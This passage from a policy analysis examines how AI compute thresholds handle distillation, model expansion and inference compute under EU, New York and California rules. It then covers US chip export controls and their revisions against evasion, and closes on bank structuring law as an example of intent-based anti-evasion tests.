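| Pistillo and Villalobos, all students of covered teachers | Teacher is above 10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, tenfold cut in the US | 10^24 FLOP against 10^25 | No |
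| Pistillo and Villalobos, tenfold cut in the EU | 3 × 10^24 FLOP against 10^24 | Yes |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | $700,000 against $5 million | No |

The EU result depends heavily on how the company distils. If the teacher supplied probabilities for all 8.3 trillion tokens instead of writing one trillion, running the teacher would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines do not mention this case, but the probabilities are private data that improve the student, so the general counting rule probably includes the compute used to produce them. The student would then exceed the EU threshold even though its own training used only 10^24 FLOP.

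The company might avoid this by training both models at once. In codistillation, which Meta used for one of the Llama 4 models, the student can learn from predictions that the teacher makes anyway during its own training. The EU excludes compute used to train the teacher but generally includes compute used to generate the student's data, and here the same operations would do both. The guidelines do not specify which rule applies in that case.

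Casper and colleagues propose counting all of the teacher's compute toward the student's total, which removes the incentive to move compute into the teacher. But this can count the same training many times. If the company distilled 50 students of different sizes from one teacher, each would have a total above 10^26 FLOP, even one small enough to run on a phone. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would avoid this, but a developer could then lower each student's total by making more students.

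Casper and colleagues use the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to show why a teacher model's training compute should be counted. DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling R1, a stronger model, and they correctly point out that V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out R1's training. But the omitted cost is probably smaller than they imply, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's own base model further, and the $6 million already includes that base model. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a closely related model, used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. If R1 took a similar amount, including it would raise the figure to roughly $7 million, not counting any failed experiments.

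A rule that covers every student of a covered teacher has no lower compute limit. A hobbyist who spent $70 on compute to train a tiny model on a frontier model's answers would have the same duties as the frontier developer. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that enforcement would be manageable because fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10^25 FLOP, and fewer than 40 above 10^24. Those figures are relevant to the tenfold cut, but they don't include everyone who trains small models on the outputs of large ones. Pistillo and Villalobos also note that a team of six developed Orca, a student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

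The tenfold cut has a lower limit but may apply too often. Many developers now include some model-written text in their training data. If any use of a teacher lowered the threshold, it would in practice fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP for most of them. The cut may also be too large. Based on the 2.5-fold saving, the equivalent threshold for a distilled model would be 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A student trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be about as capable as an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10^25, but the tenfold cut would bring the student under the law while the ordinary model stayed exempt.

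### What New York's clause did, and how it disappeared

New York's clause was much narrower than its purpose suggests. Lapowsky reports in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that legislators included it so that the act would apply to companies such as DeepSeek. But the duties fell only on large developers, and a company whose only frontier model was a student model that cost $6 million had spent 6% of the $100 million needed to count as one.

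On the published figures, DeepSeek-V3 was probably not a frontier model under the clause. Its cost was above the $5 million floor, but its teacher, R1, used far less than $100 million of compute. The clause could have applied only if DeepSeek had also distilled another company's model that met both tests.

The definition of distillation narrowed the clause further. It required a supervised learning technique, a teacher model larger than the student model, and a student with "similar or equivalent capabilities". If a company had used a frontier model's answers to train a small model to sort legal documents, the small model would not have met the last condition. Neither would a student that had learned only half of what its teacher could do, even if that half included dangerous knowledge.

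The clause also covered only one generation of distillation. It applied to students of models that had themselves crossed the 10^26 and $100 million thresholds, but not to students of those students. A developer could have distilled a large teacher into a cheap intermediate model and used that to train the model it sold. This limit protected people further down the chain, who may not know where their teacher model came from, but it also left an easy way around the clause.

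New York's clause would have mattered most to a developer that was already covered and owned both the teacher and the student model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains a teacher above the threshold, keeps it secret and sells only the student. Under the clause, a student costing more than $5 million would itself have been a frontier model, so the company would have had to test it and publish a safety protocol before deploying it. At 2024 prices, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would have bought more as prices fell.

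New York has repealed the RAISE Act's distillation clause. The governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amending text published by the New York State Senate replaces the whole article with one that does not mention distillation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms the deletion. The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after becoming law, so the clause may technically have been in force for eight days before the amendments moved the start date to January 2027.

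There is little evidence that the distillation clause was dropped because it was unworkable. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the governor complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", but the complaint was about the whole bill. Lapowsky, citing two anonymous sources, wrote that the governor had proposed replacing the entire text with California's. If so, the clause would have been dropped simply because California had no equivalent. One of the sources complained that the change let China "off the hook", though the clause might not have applied to DeepSeek anyway.

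The amended act still partly addresses the secret-teacher problem. A company with over $500 million in revenue that trained such a teacher and kept it private would still have most of the duties of a large frontier developer. But it would not have to publish a transparency report on the student, which is the model the public would use.

### Merged parents and distilled parents

The EU counts the compute used to train a merged model's parents, but not the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. According to Casper and colleagues, the European Commission's 2025 consultation draft also counted the teacher's compute. The final guidelines exclude it without giving a reason.

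There are practical reasons to treat merging and distillation differently. A developer needs the parent models' weights to merge them, so it can often find out how they were trained. Distillation may require only a subscription to someone else's service. One teacher model can also help train thousands of student models, whereas a merged model incorporates its parents' weights.

But the distinction does not depend on how capable the resulting model is. The EU adds together the compute of two unrelated models when they are averaged, though the result may be worse than either. A student model may learn most of what a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP can do, but the EU does not count the teacher's compute. If the purpose is to identify models with advanced capabilities, there is a stronger case for counting the teacher's compute than for adding up the compute of averaged models.

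Both rules are relevant when a developer builds a student out of part of its teacher, for instance by keeping every second layer of the network and then distilling. Because the European Commission counts the training behind reused weights, this student's total would include the teacher's 10^26 FLOP. In the earlier example, a student with random starting weights would total only 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that wanted to stay under the threshold would therefore start from random weights, even if that took somewhat more compute.

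The guidelines also leave it unclear when a student is a new model. Under the lifecycle rule, a student that a provider distils from its own model could count as a later stage of that model and be subject to the same duties. But excluding teacher compute would then make very little difference for those providers. The more natural reading is that a student with its own large pre-training run is a new model, while a compressed version made with little training may not be.

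### When the teacher belongs to someone else

Many people who train on a model's outputs have no connection with its developer. A hospital might use a commercial model to label 100,000 letters and train a small model on the labels. A start-up might buy a model's answers to mathematics problems and train on those. Both are technically using a teacher model, but neither knows how much compute was used to train it or even how many parameters it has.

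If a rule depends on the teacher's compute, the hospital's legal position depends on a fact that another company keeps secret. If training the teacher took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the hospital has no duties. If it took 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers all students of covered teachers, the hospital has to comply with a law on frontier models. The commercial provider may also replace the model behind its service partway through the project without disclosing how the new version was trained.

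The EU's method is easier for these users but still requires information they lack. They have to count the compute used to generate private data, which depends on how many parameters the teacher uses for each token. For most of them, the exact figure doesn't affect whether they cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the start-up buys 10 billion tokens from a model with a trillion parameters, generating them takes only 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Only a developer already close to the threshold needs a careful estimate.

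Casper and colleagues would let developers use context and market prices to estimate the compute behind queries to closed models. How they would treat the training of a commercial teacher is less clear. Their rule covers what a developer spends, including on purchases, so the start-up would count the compute needed to answer its queries. It probably would not count the teacher's original training, because it did not pay for that directly. On this reading, a developer that distils its own model counts the 10^26 FLOP used to train that model, while a competitor that distils the same model through a subscription counts almost none of it.

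That leaves a gap, because a company could set up an independent supplier to train the teacher and then buy its outputs. Casper and colleagues use a definition of a developer that includes legal entities in formal partnership, which would cover this arrangement if the companies had agreed to build the model together. It would not cover distilling a rival's model against the rival's wishes.

Unauthorised distillation is particularly hard to regulate through self-reporting, because a developer would have to admit breaking a provider's terms of use in order to declare that its model had a covered teacher. The provider may have better evidence, such as records of accounts that sent millions of systematic questions, but it also has a commercial interest in accusing competitors. A regulator could use such records to start an inquiry, but it would still need to show that the student had learned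 general abilities from the teacher, since two models can give similar answers because they trained on the same public text.

Some distillation is accidental, because the web contains a great deal of model-written text and a developer that trains on web pages will include some of it. The EU's exclusion of publicly accessible synthetic data is a sensible way to handle this. A clause on distillation could also exclude accidental cases by applying only when a developer deliberately used a particular model's outputs to reproduce that model's general capabilities. Combined with a minimum amount of compute, this test would leave out hospitals and hobbyists, but regulators would have to prove what the developer intended.

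### Growing a model from a smaller one

Model expansion saves compute by reusing weights. The developer trains a small model, adds new layers or makes the existing ones wider, and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one that starts with entirely random weights because part of it is already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos collect estimates of the saving that range from 20% to 76%. They suggest lowering the threshold for expanded models to half its normal level, or to a fifth on the most cautious assumption. For a saving of s, the compute that produces the same model as 10^26 FLOP from scratch is:

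10^26 × (1 − s)

This gives 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a saving of 20%, 5 × 10^25 for 50% and 2.4 × 10^25 for 76%. The cautious proposal rounds the last figure down to 2 × 10^25.

A single number cannot represent this range well. One method in the survey saved 76% of training compute on an image model, 60% on a small GPT model and 39% on BERT, an early language model. If a developer saves only 20%, an expanded model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to an ordinary one trained with 2.5 × 10^25. The cautious threshold would cover the expanded model even though its equivalent compute is a quarter of what the law normally requires.

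The lower threshold could also encourage waste. Suppose a developer wants a model as good as one trained from scratch with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and expansion would halve the compute needed. The cautious proposal would cover the expanded model, at 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but exempt the model trained from scratch because it falls just under 10^26. The developer could avoid the duties by training from scratch, which would cost about $31 million more in compute at 2024 prices.

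Cumulative counting already covers the more obvious evasion, in which a developer trains a model to just below the threshold and then expands it. Any compute that expansion still saves is a real gain in efficiency, and it is hard to see why a law should adjust for expansion but not for a better training algorithm that saves the same amount of compute.

### More computation for each answer

A developer can also use less compute to train a model and more at inference, when the model answers. The simplest method is to generate many answers and select the best. In one mathematics test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, making ten times as many attempts improved results about as much as training the model five times as much. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute can usually replace a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. The gains then level off, except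 in mathematics and coding, where much larger increases in inference compute continue to help.

They propose counting this extra computation towards the training threshold. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP at inference, but its developer raises this to 10^15. They describe the increase as three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but it is four. They probably meant 10^14, the figure in an earlier passage, which does give three. Increasing inference compute by three orders of magnitude is equivalent to increasing training compute by about two, so the model counts as 10^24 × 100, or 10^26 FLOP. That is well over the EU threshold but only equal to the American one, which a model has to exceed.

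The starting figure has a more serious problem. A model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP has roughly 90 billion parameters and uses about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The 10^11 therefore seems to be an amount per token, although the paper defines inference compute as an amount per request. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP, three orders of magnitude above the supposed norm. Read literally, the proposal would treat the model as a frontier model if it wrote a long letter. A workable rule would need a standard request to compare against.

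Lawmakers would also have to decide whose use of the model counts. A developer may limit how long its model can compute, but anyone who downloads the weights can generate 1,000 answers and choose the best. Counting the most computation that any user could buy would put almost every capable model over the threshold. But if the law counted only the developer's default setting, a developer could set a low default and let customers raise it.

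Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that evading a threshold by using less compute in training and more at inference may be uneconomic, because every answer costs more. That deters a mass-market service more than someone who needs only a few answers, such as an attacker looking for a flaw in one piece of software. They also concede that enforcement would be difficult in mathematics and coding, where extra inference could reduce the training compute needed by a factor of up to 10,000. A regulator applying the American threshold would then have to consider models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or more, and hundreds of models already exceeded 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2024.

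Training for reasoning has since widened the gap. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI made by training GPT-4o to reason at length. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The gains come from both better training and longer answers, so they do not show how much either contributed.

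Tools make a model more capable without further training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, gives a model access to files and programs, and OpenAI's o3 scored substantially higher with tools than without them. A formula that converts saved compute into counted compute would not include this gain, because the developer saved no compute.

### Tests of equivalent capability

A legislature can avoid separate adjustments for each technique by covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The May 16, 2024 version of California's SB 1047 took this approach. As Pistillo and Villalobos quote it, the bill covered models trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained using over 10^26 operations in 2024. The comparison would have used common benchmarks of general ability.

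This would have covered a distilled student that matched such a model, however little compute its own training used. But the standard was fixed in 2024, so if better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance each year, by 2028 it would cover models trained with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the price of computation also halved every two years, reaching that performance would cost about $1 million in 2028, down from $70 million in 2024.

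That widening is justified if the danger depends on a model's absolute level of ability, since a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous if it cost little to train. It is much harder to justify if the aim is to regulate the few companies at the frontier. The test was also difficult to apply in advance, because a developer would have had to predict its model's scores before training and decide which benchmarks were common enough to count. The final bill dropped the test and relied on compute and cost.

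The EU treats its compute threshold as a presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so models that reach an older level of capability with less compute do not qualify on that basis. The impact criterion is broader, since it could cover a widely used distilled model that is somewhat less capable than its teacher.

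When the European Commission designates a model, the extra duties start only once it informs the provider of its decision, so developers don't have to guess whether a small model has become regulated. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. Even if a provider has successfully argued that its model should not be classified, the Commission can still designate the model later.

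The Act can also cover a distilled model because of its capabilities, though less predictably. A model counts as posing systemic risk as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that it has them. On a literal reading, a student model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best models would be covered immediately, without a decision by the European Commission. But the guidelines currently require notification only when a model crosses a compute threshold, so the provider would have the duties that apply to a systemic-risk model without having to report it. In practice the Commission would probably designate such a model, which would also settle when the duties began.

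For a distilled model, a decision of this kind is fairer than an automatic rule about teachers, because the regulator can judge the student by what it can do and leave out the hospital's letter-sorter. It requires staff who can test models and identify the important ones. It also tends to come late, since evidence of a model's ability may appear only after release. A provider that offers its student as an online service can still add safeguards then, but if it has published the weights, other people will already have copies that neither the provider nor the European Commission can recall. An automatic rule is therefore most useful when a developer distils its own frontier model and plans to release the student openly, because the developer knows the teacher's compute and can test the student before release.

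## Chip export controls: a threshold repeatedly redrawn against evasion

The laws discussed so far regulate AI models and the companies that develop them. The United States also restricts sales of the chips used for training, through export controls written by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A seller needs a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to certain countries or buyers. BIS set its first numerical limits for these chips in October 2022 and has revised the controls repeatedly since, often after companies found legal ways around them. These controls have a longer record of anti-evasion changes than any other compute rule.

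Chips are easier to regulate than models in one respect. A manufacturer publishes each chip's rated speed, so a seller knows before a sale whether the chip exceeds a limit. A model's training compute builds up over time, and outsiders usually can't see it. The harder questions in export control concern the buyer, who may resell the chips, rent them out or be owned by a restricted company.

### Two measurements of a chip

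BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP at that precision is almost the same. Multiplying by bit length therefore stops a manufacturer from lowering the figure by quoting the speed at a different precision. If TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts.

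The other measurement is performance density:

Performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

Only the chip area built with three-dimensional transistors counts towards performance density. An H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

### The 2022 test and Nvidia's response

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first limits. A chip needed a licence for China only if its performance, calculated much like TPP, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The 600 figure appears in ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Requiring both left out fast chips that were hard to combine, such as those in gaming cards.

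Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it. Nvidia then produced the A800 for China, with the same TPP but a connection speed of 400. It also sold the H800, a version of the H100 with the connection speed cut from 900 to 400. Both chips performed AI calculations as fast as the originals, and neither needed a licence.

Nvidia followed the rule as written, and the slower connections made the chips less useful for large training runs. But BIS later concluded that some chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled. DeepSeek was still able to train its V3 model on H800s.

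### What each change in 2023 did

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection-speed condition and added a density test. A chip now faced the strictest controls if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The table applies both versions of the rule to six Nvidia chips, using their rated speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB per second) | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
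|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Not covered | Covered |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 64 | 8.7 | Not covered | Covered, but eligible for an exception |
| L4 (small data centre chip) | 1,936 | 64 | 6.6 | Not covered | Covered |

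Removing the connection-speed condition was enough to cover the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, because all three have a TPP above 4,800. They also meet the density test, but BIS needed that test only to cover the L4 and other chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800.

BIS added the density test to stop buyers from replacing restricted chips with a larger number of smaller ones. If a manufacturer divided the A100's design into three chips, each with a third of its area and speed, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would still have the A100's density of 6.0, so the rule would cover all three. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 meets the density threshold of 5.92 if its area is about 811 square millimetres, which is close to the size of an A100. The test therefore covers smaller chips that pack in processing power about as tightly as a full-sized restricted chip.

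This test serves the purpose of an aggregation rule without requiring BIS to find out how many chips a customer has bought or whether they form one cluster. It therefore avoids much of the monitoring needed to find split training runs, but it also covers a customer who wants a single L4 to run a small model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the revised controls cover weaker data centre chips and powerful gaming chips, "not just those chips needed to train frontier AI models".

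BIS also created a lower tier for data centre chips that it considered less powerful but still useful to a well-funded developer of large models. A chip falls into this tier if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density is between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is between 3.2 and 5.92.

### Why a gaming card needed an exception

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for playing video games, although people also use it for AI. It performs about 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

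330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285

This is about 10% above the limit. The card's TPP didn't matter under the 2022 rule because its connection speed was only about a tenth of the required 600 gigabytes per second.

BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP was below 4,800. It wanted to keep the new tests from covering more and more consumer chips as these became faster. The RTX 4090 did not qualify because its TPP was too high.

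BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing for such chips and for the lower tier of data centre chips. A seller could export an RTX 4090 to China without a licence if it had a written purchase order and notified BIS first. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to object. One notification covered all shipments under a purchase order, and a shop reselling the card within China did not have to notify anyone. The exception did not cover sales to military users.

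The exception reduced the burden on ordinary sellers, but it gave BIS information about sales of consumer products the 2022 rule had not covered. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips that fell below the strictest limits but still required notification and might face tighter restrictions later.

Nvidia also made a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Its density is about 7.7, so the same chip would need a licence if Nvidia designed or marketed it for data centres. That condition spares gamers, but sellers can influence whether it applies by how they present a product.

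### Chips designed for the new limits

A manufacturer could still avoid the density test by making the chips small enough. If it divided the A100's design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248, below the test's minimum of 1,600. The buyer would have to buy and connect four times as many chips, which makes this less attractive than buying an A800 had been.

Nvidia took a different approach with the H20, which it designed for China after the 2023 revision. The H20 is about as large as an H100 but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It falls outside both tiers because its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, just under 3.2. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the rated speed of one H100.

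The density formula encourages this kind of waste because unused circuits still count towards a chip's area and so lower its density. Some proposals for expanded models would similarly make it worthwhile to train a model less efficiently. The waste in the H20 did serve the control's purpose, since China received a much slower chip. The US government still told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence for the H20, then began granting licences that summer.

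This power to restrict a particular product or transaction lets BIS respond without changing the limits for everyone. It also makes the rule less predictable, because a manufacturer may still need permission to sell a chip designed to stay below every published limit.

### From the chip to the buyer

Buyers can also evade an export control by having chips shipped to another country. In 2023, BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to other countries from which buyers might divert chips. The licence requirements effectively reached 43 countries, according to Mondaq's 2023 account.

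BIS expected to approve licence applications for most of the added countries, but to refuse them if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A university in one of the added countries would therefore probably get its chips, but only after its supplier applied for a licence. Most of the buyers covered were of no concern to BIS, but it accepted this in order to find the few it wanted to stop.

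BIS also applied the headquarters test worldwide, so a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by having chips delivered to a data centre in Europe. But it could still rent computing power from someone else. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that customers in China could do this, and BIS replied that it was considering a response.

That response came in full on November 19, 2026, in the rule that also introduced the customer checks described earlier. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies headquartered in the restricted countries. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* explains that the aim is to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries.

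Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,824); The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates about 750. At 50% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is enough for a company to cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but it would need more than eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

It is unclear whether BIS adds together the computing used by unrelated customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the limit as applying to computing provided to "companies", while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to a single company. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s from the same data centre, they would together use about 12.7 million TPP. The supplier would need a licence if BIS combines their use,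 but not if it applies the limit to each company separately.

The 2026 rule can also apply after a sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that already has the chips may need authorisation if it starts renting them to restricted companies on this scale. BIS exempted computing used only to recommend products or content, provided that someone files a report. This exempts ordinary online shops and social media companies from the licence requirement.

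The 2026 rule counts linked data centres together, whereas BIS's earlier rules on supercomputers limited the space a system could occupy. They defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is about the volume of a room 20 metres long, 15 metres wide and 4 metres high. BIS explained that it did not mean the definition to cover computers connected over long distances through the internet.

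Some suppliers may also find that they broke an older rule without realising it. In 2026, BIS stated that its 2023 headquarters test had always covered chips in a data centre where a restricted company had remote use of more than half of the computing power, and it advised companies in violation to report themselves. Holland & Knight call this an expansive "clarification". Suppliers had good reason to think that the test applied only to chips going to the restricted company itself, though BIS can argue that it had intended the wider scope.

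Rules aimed at hidden buyers also affect chip designers. BIS (2026) describes a presumption, introduced in January 2025, that certain advanced chips from contract manufacturers belong in the strictest category unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. One way to show this depends on who designed the chip. After the November changes, Israeli designers can no longer qualify as "authorized", and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved. Some of these companies may design chips unrelated to AI.

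### Counting owners together

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. A separate subsidiary could traditionally avoid these restrictions if its own name was not on the list. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extended the restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by listed parties. The same ownership test applies to parties on a list of military users and to some sanctioned people and companies. The rule covers exports generally, including chips, aircraft parts and laboratory equipment.

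BIS adds together the shares of all listed owners. As National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains, if one listed company owns 30% of a manufacturer and another owns 20%, the rule covers the manufacturer, even if the two owners did not coordinate. If the owners face different restrictions, the stricter ones generally apply to the manufacturer.

The rule also applies to indirect ownership. Suppose a listed company owns half of company A, A owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C. The rule covers all three, although the listed company's share of C is only 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the listed company owned 49% of A and A owned all of B, the rule would cover neither. Unlike California's affiliate clause, the rule does not count control through board seats alone, so a listed company could take a half-owned subsidiary outside the rule by selling a 1% stake, and still run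 it.

Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) reports that BIS wanted to stop restricted companies from operating through "legally distinct" affiliates. For a subsidiary created to buy restricted goods, the rule restores the scope of the original listing. A joint venture that existed long before either owner was listed is more likely to be covered incidentally.

The number of companies this adds is uncertain, because BIS lists the owners but not the affiliates. Exporters have to trace ownership themselves, often through private or incomplete records. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but not how much, it must determine the share, get a licence or confirm that an exception applies. A customer that is only 5% owned by a listed party may therefore be unable to buy because it can't prove the figure.

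The rule had been in force for about six weeks when BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its export controls on rare earth minerals. The suspension was due to last a year, but on November 9, 2026, BIS extended it through January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, the rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

The text of the rule has not changed. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), BIS did not consider public comments on the rule when it extended the suspension, so the suspension is not evidence that BIS thought the rule covered too many innocent companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty to investigate unclear ownership continues during the suspension, so some of the extra checking may continue without the rule.

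### Restrictions that BIS dropped or relaxed

BIS did narrow one anti-evasion clause because of complaints. Besides the new categories for AI chips and computers, the 2022 rule covered products in any other category that matched or exceeded their performance. A server that also encrypted data, for example, was still covered even if it belonged in the category for encryption products. Companies objected that they would have to check enormous numbers of products, so in 2023 BIS replaced the general wording with a list of nine categories. This kept most of the protection, and sellers knew which categories to check.

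The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 was much broader. It would have required licences worldwide for the most powerful chips, limited how many some countries could receive and controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced models. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS formally rescinded it with the remote-access rule in November 2026. The formal rescission gave few sellers any practical freedom, and sellers shipping to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil faced a new licence requirement on the same day.

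BIS has also made some powerful chips easier to sell without changing the limits that determine which chips need a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the expectation of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, whose TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit, still needs a licence but qualifies for this review. Among other conditions, BIS (2026) requires sufficient supply in the United States, adequate security at the recipient and independent testing of the chip's performance.

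These decisions suggest that not every expansion of the chip controls was a response to evasion. Even in 2023, BIS's press release listed the changes to the chip limits separately from the measures against circumvention (BIS, 2023). BIS said it removed the connection-speed condition because of public comments, new technology and a review of the earlier rule's effect on national security. It justified the density test as a way to stop workarounds, but also said it wanted to control a wider range of chips because less powerful ones could still train advanced military AI.

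Since then, diplomacy has had more influence on the controls. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) observes that the government increasingly uses export controls as a tool of foreign policy, where it once used them mainly for national security. The Affiliates Rule depends on a trade truce. BIS eased controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, then added a new licence requirement there in November, with an exception for approved companies. A law on training compute would not usually change for such reasons. The density test is the closest parallel to such a law because it deals with split computing power.

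## Intent tests and mechanical tests in other anti-evasion laws

The density test for chips applies whether a buyer chose small chips to avoid a limit or needed less computing power. It is a mechanical test, because it depends only on facts that anyone can measure. An intent test applies only to people who arranged their affairs to avoid a threshold. Drafters of an anti-circumvention clause have to choose one of these tests or combine them.

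In the earlier example, one company split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to escape a threshold of 10^26, and another reached the same total by improving an old model a year later. A mechanical rule covers both companies, while an intent test leaves out the second and covers the first only if a regulator can prove why it split the run. The first company might reply that it had divided the work between two subsidiaries with separate budgets, and the technical records would look much the same either way.

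The better test depends on how common and how harmful each test's errors are. Suppose ten developers exceed the threshold only when a regulator adds their runs together. Three of them split their runs on purpose, but the regulator could prove this against only one. A mechanical test would cover all ten, including seven that evaded nothing. An intent test would cover one and miss two evaders. The mechanical test is better only if missing one evader does more harm than regulating 3.5 innocent developers. Nobody has such figures for AI, but US banking law has long applied both tests to the same conduct.

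### Splitting bank deposits

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. They must also report smaller ones that together exceed $10,000 in a single day, as the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) explains. This rule is mechanical, so a shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report, whatever the reason for the two trips. An unnecessary report is little trouble for the shopkeeper, because the bank fills in the form. But a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday triggers no report.

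Congress closed this gap in 1986 with an intent test. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to split a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules, or to help someone else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender breaks another US law at the same time or structures money as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The offence has no time window, so deposits weeks apart can count.

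In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what the government must prove about a customer's state of mind. Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay part of a $160,000 debt. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000. He admitted that he wanted to avoid the reports, but argued that the government also had to prove he knew that splitting the money was illegal.

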